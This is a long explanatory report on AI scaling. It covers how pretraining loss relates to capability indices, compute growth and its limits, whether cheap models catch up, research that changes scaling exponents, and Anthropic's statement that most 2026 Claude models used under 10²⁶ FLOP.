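| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | none | up 10.5 |
| Anthropic's August internal model | Opus 5.5 | up 0.005 | up 1.6 |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5.2 | down 0.013 | up 9.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Using these two models to estimate how much ability improves per nat of loss reduction would give about 11,000 points. The same calculation with o3 and GPT-4.5 would suggest that lower loss makes models worse.

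A chart of ability against loss for released models is therefore weak evidence of what pretraining contributes. Crediting all of o3's 22 points to scaling up pretraining overstates its returns, since pretraining hardly changed. It would also be wrong to take OpenAI's long plateau in loss as proof that its models had stopped improving, because post-training had its most productive period so far during that plateau.

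The loss still matters for what post-training can achieve. Raschka describes pretraining as the foundation for later gains. According to 机器之心, OpenAI found that as the loss fell, models could do more tasks without a chain of thought (written-out reasoning). Writing out reasoning doesn't lower the loss itself, so the finding suggests that better pretraining lets a model do in one step some of what it would otherwise have to work through in writing.

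### Why the capability indices did not bend

If a lower loss makes models more capable, measures of ability should have shown a bend when OpenAI's loss dropped suddenly in early 2026. METR found no bend at that time in either the ECI or its own METR Capability Index. Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarizes. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports and does not necessarily endorse them.

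A model's score seems to depend on both how good the pretrained model is and how well the finished model uses many output tokens, for example to reason through a problem or check its work. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so progress in either area can raise a score. The balance between the two has changed over time in OpenAI's models. For two years, better use of output tokens could have raised scores while the loss did not improve, and in 2026 better pretraining could have become the main source of gains.

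For this to work, gains from using output tokens must have slowed at about the time that pretraining sped up, or the two together would have produced a visible acceleration. That coincidence is believable if a company moves its researchers and computing power from one to the other. A direct test would be whether scores on tasks that models must answer without writing out any reasoning started rising faster in early 2026.

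The capability indices have also changed slope at other times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, points out that the growth rate of the best ECI score roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that OpenAI's models alone caused the change. Anthropic's rate of progress also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Many people attribute that change to coding agents that help with research, but nostalgebraist asks why it isn't the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later at a different company.

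Neither bend coincides with the change in OpenAI's loss, and each company sped up only once. This fits the view that post-training has determined when measured ability accelerates. It also weakens a common argument for the steady-returns reading, which is that a straight line in an index over several years suggests one process that continues to work. OpenAI's line seems to have come from two processes that operated at different times.

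### Ability at a fixed loss

Ivanov tried to measure how much models improve when their pretraining does not. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, for which he could get both an ECI score and the underlying pretrained model. He then fitted

ECI = a − b · L + c · t

where L is the pretrained model's log-perplexity, adjusted so that it does not depend on the tokenizer, and t is the release date of the finished model. The constant c is the number of points that models gain per year at the same perplexity.

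At a fixed perplexity, scores rose 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast, with an interval of 35% to 75%. Measuring perplexity on code, web text or other material gave about the same result. Limiting the data to one company's models could change it more, though 52% stayed within the margin of error.

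The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores, but that is less impressive than it sounds because some models in the sample are more than a hundred times the size of others. The date also captures every change over those 18 months that does not show up in perplexity, including better reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, but also any tuning to popular benchmarks and any training on the output of stronger closed models. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models. Nearly all of OpenAI's gain between GPT-4o and o3 came at a fixed loss, so the share of gains made without lowering the loss was once much higher there.

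The other 48% is about 6.4 points a year, close to the 6 points a year that Epoch AI found among models without reasoning. On these figures, extra pretraining compute contributed at most 6.4 points a year to the open-weight models, and probably less, because better data and algorithms also lower perplexity. Anthropic has said that its own recent gains came more from such improvements than from larger training runs.

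## Turning gains per tenfold into gains per year and per dollar

Progress per year depends on how often compute grows tenfold as well as on what each tenfold brings. If compute multiplies by g every year, then

years per tenfold = 1 / log₁₀ g

The table applies this formula to three growth rates. Growth of 4.5-fold a year is close to the past trend for the largest training runs. The 12-fold rate comes from Ord's essay for Forethought, which multiplies Epoch AI's estimates of fourfold annual growth in physical compute and a threefold annual gain from better algorithms. Growth of 1.3-fold is roughly what a developer would get if its budget stopped rising and only its chips improved. The last column assumes that each tenfold increase adds ten points to the ECI, the middle of the range estimated from Llama models.

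| Growth in compute per year | Time for a tenfold | Tenfolds in five years | Loss removed per year, 2020 law | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 1.5 years | 3.3 | 7.2% | 6.5 |
| 12-fold, effective compute | 11 months | 5.4 | 12% | 11 |
| 1.3-fold | 8.8 years | 0.6 | 1.3% | 1.1 |

Someone who fully accepts the steady-returns reading can therefore still expect AI progress to slow almost to a halt if they think compute will soon grow by only 30% a year.

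Equal gains per tenfold increase in compute become equal gains per year only if compute multiplies by the same factor every year. If it grows by a fixed amount instead, each gain takes longer than the last. Suppose a developer's largest run takes one unit of compute and each year's run takes one unit more than the last. The first tenfold increase takes nine years, the second takes 90 and the third takes 900.

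Forecasts often count better algorithms twice by adding a separate allowance for them to the 12-fold rate, which already includes them.

### How many tenfolds are left

Estimates of past growth in physical compute agree fairly well. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses fivefold growth a year for 2010 to 2022, and Ord uses fourfold. GPT-4.5 is one of the largest training runs with a public compute estimate. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure Ord gives, and GPT-4.5 took ten times as much, then GPT-4.5 took about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

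Ord expects limits on money, power, chip fabrication or training data to end this growth eventually. A rough calculation shows how soon each might do so. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2021 and that this amount grows 1.4-fold each year, which gives 5.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2026. The chip and power estimates are based on the training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which took 30.8 million hours of chip time on 16,000 Nvidia H100s and might have drawn 16 megawatts at its peak (Lu 2025, *The Race to Efficiency*). If each chip performed 350 trillion useful operations per second, the run used about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 80 days. The text column uses the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

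| Size of run | Cost | H100 chips for 80 days | Peak power | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $190 million | 41,000 | 41 megawatts | 18 trillion tokens |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | $1.9 billion | 410,000 | 410 megawatts | 58 trillion tokens |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | $19 billion | 4.1 million | 4.1 gigawatts | 180 trillion tokens |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | $190 billion | 41 million | 41 gigawatts | 580 trillion tokens |

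A large nuclear reactor supplies about one gigawatt, so the run in the last row would need about 40 reactors. On these figures, a very rich company could probably manage two tenfold increases beyond 10²⁶ FLOP, but a third looks out of reach for now. These limits can ease. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, three tenfold increases take 4.6 years, and by then cheaper hardware would have reduced the $190 billion to about $40 billion. The run would also need less power if it used newer chips, which do more operations per watt, or lasted longer than 80 days.

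Data may run short before money does. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that developers train frontier models at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio of text to parameters. At 100 times the ratio, every figure in the last column is ten times larger. Developers already supplement their data with machine-written text. If that text turns out to help little, Patel and Han expect the main driver of pretraining progress to stall, though they say they have no active reason to think this will happen.

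### Poor returns, room to spend and a large prize

Ord reconciles the two readings in his Forethought essay by calling AI progress impressive as a function of time, even if not as a function of resources. Quadrupling infrastructure every year is a remarkable feat of logistics, but he counts it as a cost, not a benefit. He thinks progress per dollar is probably getting worse on most measures.

He then argues that people like Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, found the scaling laws so encouraging because they saw a lot of room to raise spending. A large company could pay for a run thousands of times larger than any earlier machine-learning experiment. The returns could also be enormous, because AI might eventually replace more than half of all human labour and bring forward discoveries that would otherwise take centuries. Developers wouldn't need to raise all the money in advance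 if each model earned enough to fund the next. They also might not have to rely on scaling the whole way if models became good enough to improve the algorithms themselves.

The claim about progress per dollar needs qualifying because effective compute keeps getting cheaper. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware gets 1.4 times cheaper, a fixed budget buys 4.2 times as much effective compute each year, or ten times as much every 19 months. On the steady-returns reading, a developer who never raised its budget would still make steady progress.

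Progress gets expensive when a developer wants it faster than a fixed budget allows, and Ord is right about this part of the cost. To quadruple physical compute every year, a developer has to raise its spending about 2.9-fold annually. If it starts at $100 million, the first year's increase is about $190 million and buys 0.46 of a tenfold increase in compute beyond what the fixed budget would have provided. The fifth year's increase buys the same gain for $12.4 billion.

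Whether the spending pays off depends on revenue. Ord notes that if revenue grows faster than in proportion to compute, investment has increasing returns, and one would expect a few companies that each invest as much as they can, which resembles the actual industry. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that revenue has so far grown fast enough to justify the expense, and calls revenue a "singularly important metric" of AI capabilities. OpenAI's statement that its compute and revenue both tripled each year also supports this. If hardware gets 1.4 times cheaper each year, tripling compute costs only 2.1 times as much, so revenue would have grown faster than the compute bill.

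The margin could disappear quickly. If a company spends a quarter of its revenue on training and raises that spending 2.9-fold a year, and its revenue growth slows to 50% a year, training will cost more than its entire revenue in a little over two years. Investors could cover the difference for a while, so scaling can continue after revenue no longer justifies it. Revenue growth during a boom is also weak evidence that more compute caused it, as Ord argued in his exchange with West.

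### Whether cheap models catch up

Diminishing returns could help people with small budgets. In *Meek Models*, Gundlach and colleagues argue that if the leaders gain less and less from each increase in spending, everyone else will eventually come close to matching them. They compare a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a frontier developer whose spending grows 3.57-fold a year. Both start with the same budget, use the same kind of text and follow a Chinchilla-style law:

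L = 1070 / C^0.155 + 1.7

For both developers, hardware also improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year and the frontier developer's grows 14-fold. The table shows the equation's results.

| Years | Frontier budget | Meek loss | Frontier loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
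| 10 | $340 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 1.74 | 1.70 | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then closes, even though the frontier developer's budget ends up almost 200 million times larger. It closes because both losses are approaching the same floor, and the frontier model's loss nears it first.

A smaller exponent delays the peak. Gundlach and colleagues also try 0.057, the 2020 value for a fixed number of tokens per step, and find that the gap keeps widening for about ten years. So the weak returns that critics of scaling cite would protect a leader's position for longer, because the cheaper model's loss also falls slowly.

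People who only want to use a model might catch up sooner. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the price of running a model of given quality falls ninefold a year, so a fixed budget per token soon pays for the best model available. They found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had moved much closer to the best models overall on a public leaderboard. Their evidence on training is weaker, because the gap between small and large models seemed constant or growing when judged by parameter counts.

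The argument assumes that loss is the right thing to compare. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how many tokens an ideal judge must read to tell which of two models predicts text better, with a 5% chance of error. Their formula gives about 13 tokens when the gap is widest and 78 after fifteen years, which is still only a short paragraph. They acknowledge that tiny differences in average loss can correspond to large differences in ability, and that reinforcement learning may take models beyond imitating a fixed body of human text.

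The same three researchers returned to this problem a year later with two colleagues (Fogelson et al.). They prove that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score or the chance of beating a person at chess. A budget smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a data centre has little room to do better. If a measure has no upper limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C. That is extremely slow, since log log C rises only as much between 10²⁰ and 10⁴⁰ FLOP as it does between 10¹⁰ and 10²⁰.

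A capability that grows with the logarithm of compute easily passes that threshold. If each tenfold increase in compute adds ten ECI points, the frontier developer's lead in *Meek Models* grows by 5.5 points a year indefinitely. After ten years the lead would be 55 points, even though the gap in loss would have shrunk to 0.09 nats. The catch-up argument therefore conflicts with the steady-returns reading, at least for abilities with no natural ceiling.

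Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants it to be correct. Her satisfaction can't go above 100%, so cheap models will eventually serve her about as well as expensive ones. The other wants to hand over ever longer projects, so he will keep benefiting from the largest model he can afford. An AI company's return on its spending depends on how many of its customers are like the second engineer.

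### Whether research changes the exponent

The calculations so far follow Ord in assuming that better algorithms change the constant but not the exponent. If he is right, a better method saves the same share of compute at every scale. But if research can raise the exponent, that share grows as models get larger, and the returns to compute improve.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training old and new kinds of language model at a range of sizes. They compared a modern transformer with an older design that lacked most improvements made since 2017, and with an LSTM, the type of network that researchers commonly used for language before transformers. After subtracting a floor of 1.9 nats, they measured these exponents:

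| Model | Exponent for reducible loss |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Older transformer | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

The switch from LSTMs to transformers changed the exponent, which contradicts Ord. With these values, every tenfold increase in a transformer's compute makes its advantage over an LSTM about 2.4 times larger. The improvements since 2017 support Ord, because they barely changed the exponent.

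Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the training compute they use for 2023. They estimate that algorithms had by then become 3,360 times as efficient as an LSTM. The transformer and the move to Chinchilla's balance between model size and training text account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The total gain might be only 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the gain from hardware over the same decade.

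This is a very long extrapolation, so the direction of the result is more convincing than its size. The largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, and changing the difference between the two main exponents by 25% can move the 3,360 figure as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. Few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs well, so better settings might also narrow the difference.

Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether the exponents depend on the data and the details of the network. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that general features of today's models fix the exponents regardless of either. In its theory, one part of the reducible loss is inversely proportional to the network's width, another to its depth, and a third to the cube root of training time. With the best ratio of width to depth, the exponents are 1/3 for both parameters and data. The formula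 ab/(a+b) combines these into a compute exponent of 1/6, or about 0.167, which is between the two Chinchilla estimates of 0.154 and 0.178.

That is a good match, and data from two other model families also fit. But Liu and Gore mostly set the exponents in advance and fitted only the coefficients, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They present universality as a hypothesis that still needs checking. They also predict that looped transformers, which send text through the same layers several times, should change the coefficients but not the exponents.

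Three months later, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues trained such networks for *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026). Looping alone did not improve the exponent. Growing the model during training improved it most, which they did by copying the middle layers partway through and then training the copies separately. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, an ordinary transformer needed 1.30 times as much compute as the growing model to reach the same loss, and at 10²⁰ it needed 1.55 times as much. The researchers then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times the largest compute in the fit, and its loss was slightly lower than predicted.

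The effect is real but small. A compute saving that grows from 1.30-fold to 1.55-fold over two tenfold increases in compute corresponds to an exponent about 4% higher. In the Chinchilla law, that would raise the exponent from 0.154 to 0.160, and a tenfold increase in compute would remove 30.8% of the reducible loss, up from 29.9%. Chen and colleagues project a 2.7-fold saving at 10²⁵ FLOP, which would be worth a great deal of money but would not change the general shape of the returns. The result also took careful tuning. When they gave one of the new designs the settings of an ordinary transformer, its improvement in the exponent disappeared, so other researchers could easily have missed similar effects.

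Ord's claim therefore describes most research since 2017 well, but it isn't a law, since a new architecture has raised the exponent before.

### Efficiency gains and a small exponent

Research can offset a small exponent without changing it. Lu makes this argument in *The Race to Efficiency* by combining the scaling law with hardware and software that double in efficiency γ times a year. If power use stays constant, the loss after t years, as a share of the loss at the start, is

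R = (1 + (2^(γt) − 1) / (γ ln 2))^(−0.048)

Lu asks how long it takes to reduce the loss by 32%, from 1 nat to 0.68. With no efficiency gains, this takes 3,000 times the hardware or about 3,000 years. If efficiency doubles every two years, as in Moore's law, it takes 20 years. If efficiency doubles every six months, the formula gives about six years. Once efficiency has been doubling for a while, the loss falls by a nearly constant percentage each year, about 6% when efficiency doubles every six months.

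The 4.2-fold annual gain from algorithms and hardware amounts to just over two doublings a year, so Lu's faster case is close to recent estimates. The first version of the argument assumed that the loss has no floor. In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) adds a floor and concludes, more carefully, that efficiency makes it cheaper to move along the curve without changing the curve, so scaling can continue only while efficiency keeps doubling. Lu does not explain what would sustain the doublings.

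Patel and Han tried to find out where past gains came from. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building models and a public collection of text. They then trained small models on different combinations of the two and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is well below the threefold yearly rate in Ord's calculation.

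Scale may explain part of the difference. Patel and Han think better architectures helped mainly by making very large runs possible, since training a big model can fail in many ways that training a small one doesn't. They also suspect that careful selection of text helps small models most, because these have little capacity to waste. Their result is therefore a poor guide to how gains at the frontier divide between data and models.

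If some algorithms work better at larger scale, part of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from growth in compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so algorithms seem to have improved 3.3-fold. But with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the new methods match the old ones using 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 2.5-fold gain.

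Davidson considers this a small correction, because companies probably compare methods every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. The correction matters more in comparisons over a decade. It also means the two factors in effective compute, physical compute and algorithms, are not independent. If physical compute stopped growing, Ord's 12-fold rate might fall below the threefold rate that algorithms seem to provide on their own.

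### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

On 4 December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and second author on the 2020 scaling-law paper, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took considerably less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). The models under 10²⁶ FLOP included some that advanced the frontier. Many outsiders had assumed that the best models of 2026 took far more compute than their predecessors, but McCandlish said that people overestimate what the company uses. He credited much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. The compute figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to a LessWrong post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

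Because of the word "most", the statement would still be true if Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had taken more than 10²⁶, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so other companies' totals may be higher.

Even so, the figure is far below the trend. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the largest runs had grown 4.5-fold a year since its release in March 2023, they would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ by November 2026. Most Claude models took less than a fiftieth of that, so an estimate of their compute from the industry trend would have been too high by more than one and a half tenfolds.

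The figure weakens forecasts based only on physical compute. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses five times as much compute as GPT-4's. That is 0.7 of a tenfold increase, which corresponds to about seven ECI points at the rate measured on Llama models. On Anthropic's version of the index, the score of its best released model rose by 49 points between June 2024 and November 2026. Even if Fable 5.2 used ten times the 10²⁶ limit, physical compute would explain only about 17 of those points. Better algorithms, data and post-training must have contributed most of the rest.

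Ord's objection to exponentially growing inputs is somewhat weaker here, because the input to a single run seems to have grown much less than he assumed. Supporters of steady returns can say that effective compute kept growing, but researchers usually infer the algorithmic part of effective compute from how well models perform. If every unexplained improvement counts as algorithmic efficiency, each tenfold increase in effective compute will bring the expected gain by definition. To avoid this circularity, researchers have to measure the efficiency gain separately, for example by training models with old and new methods on the same amount of compute.

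Laws that use physical compute to decide which models to regulate face a similar difficulty. 机器之心 reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP, which most of the year's Claude models would not reach. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. If algorithms keep cutting the compute needed to a third each year, that change would offset only about two years of progress, because a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would by then take 10²⁵.

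Compute still matters to a company's budget. 机器之心 also reports Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, but that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Companies need large amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The total for a training run excludes the cost of finding the better algorithm it uses, so we can infer little about that cost from a low figure for one model.
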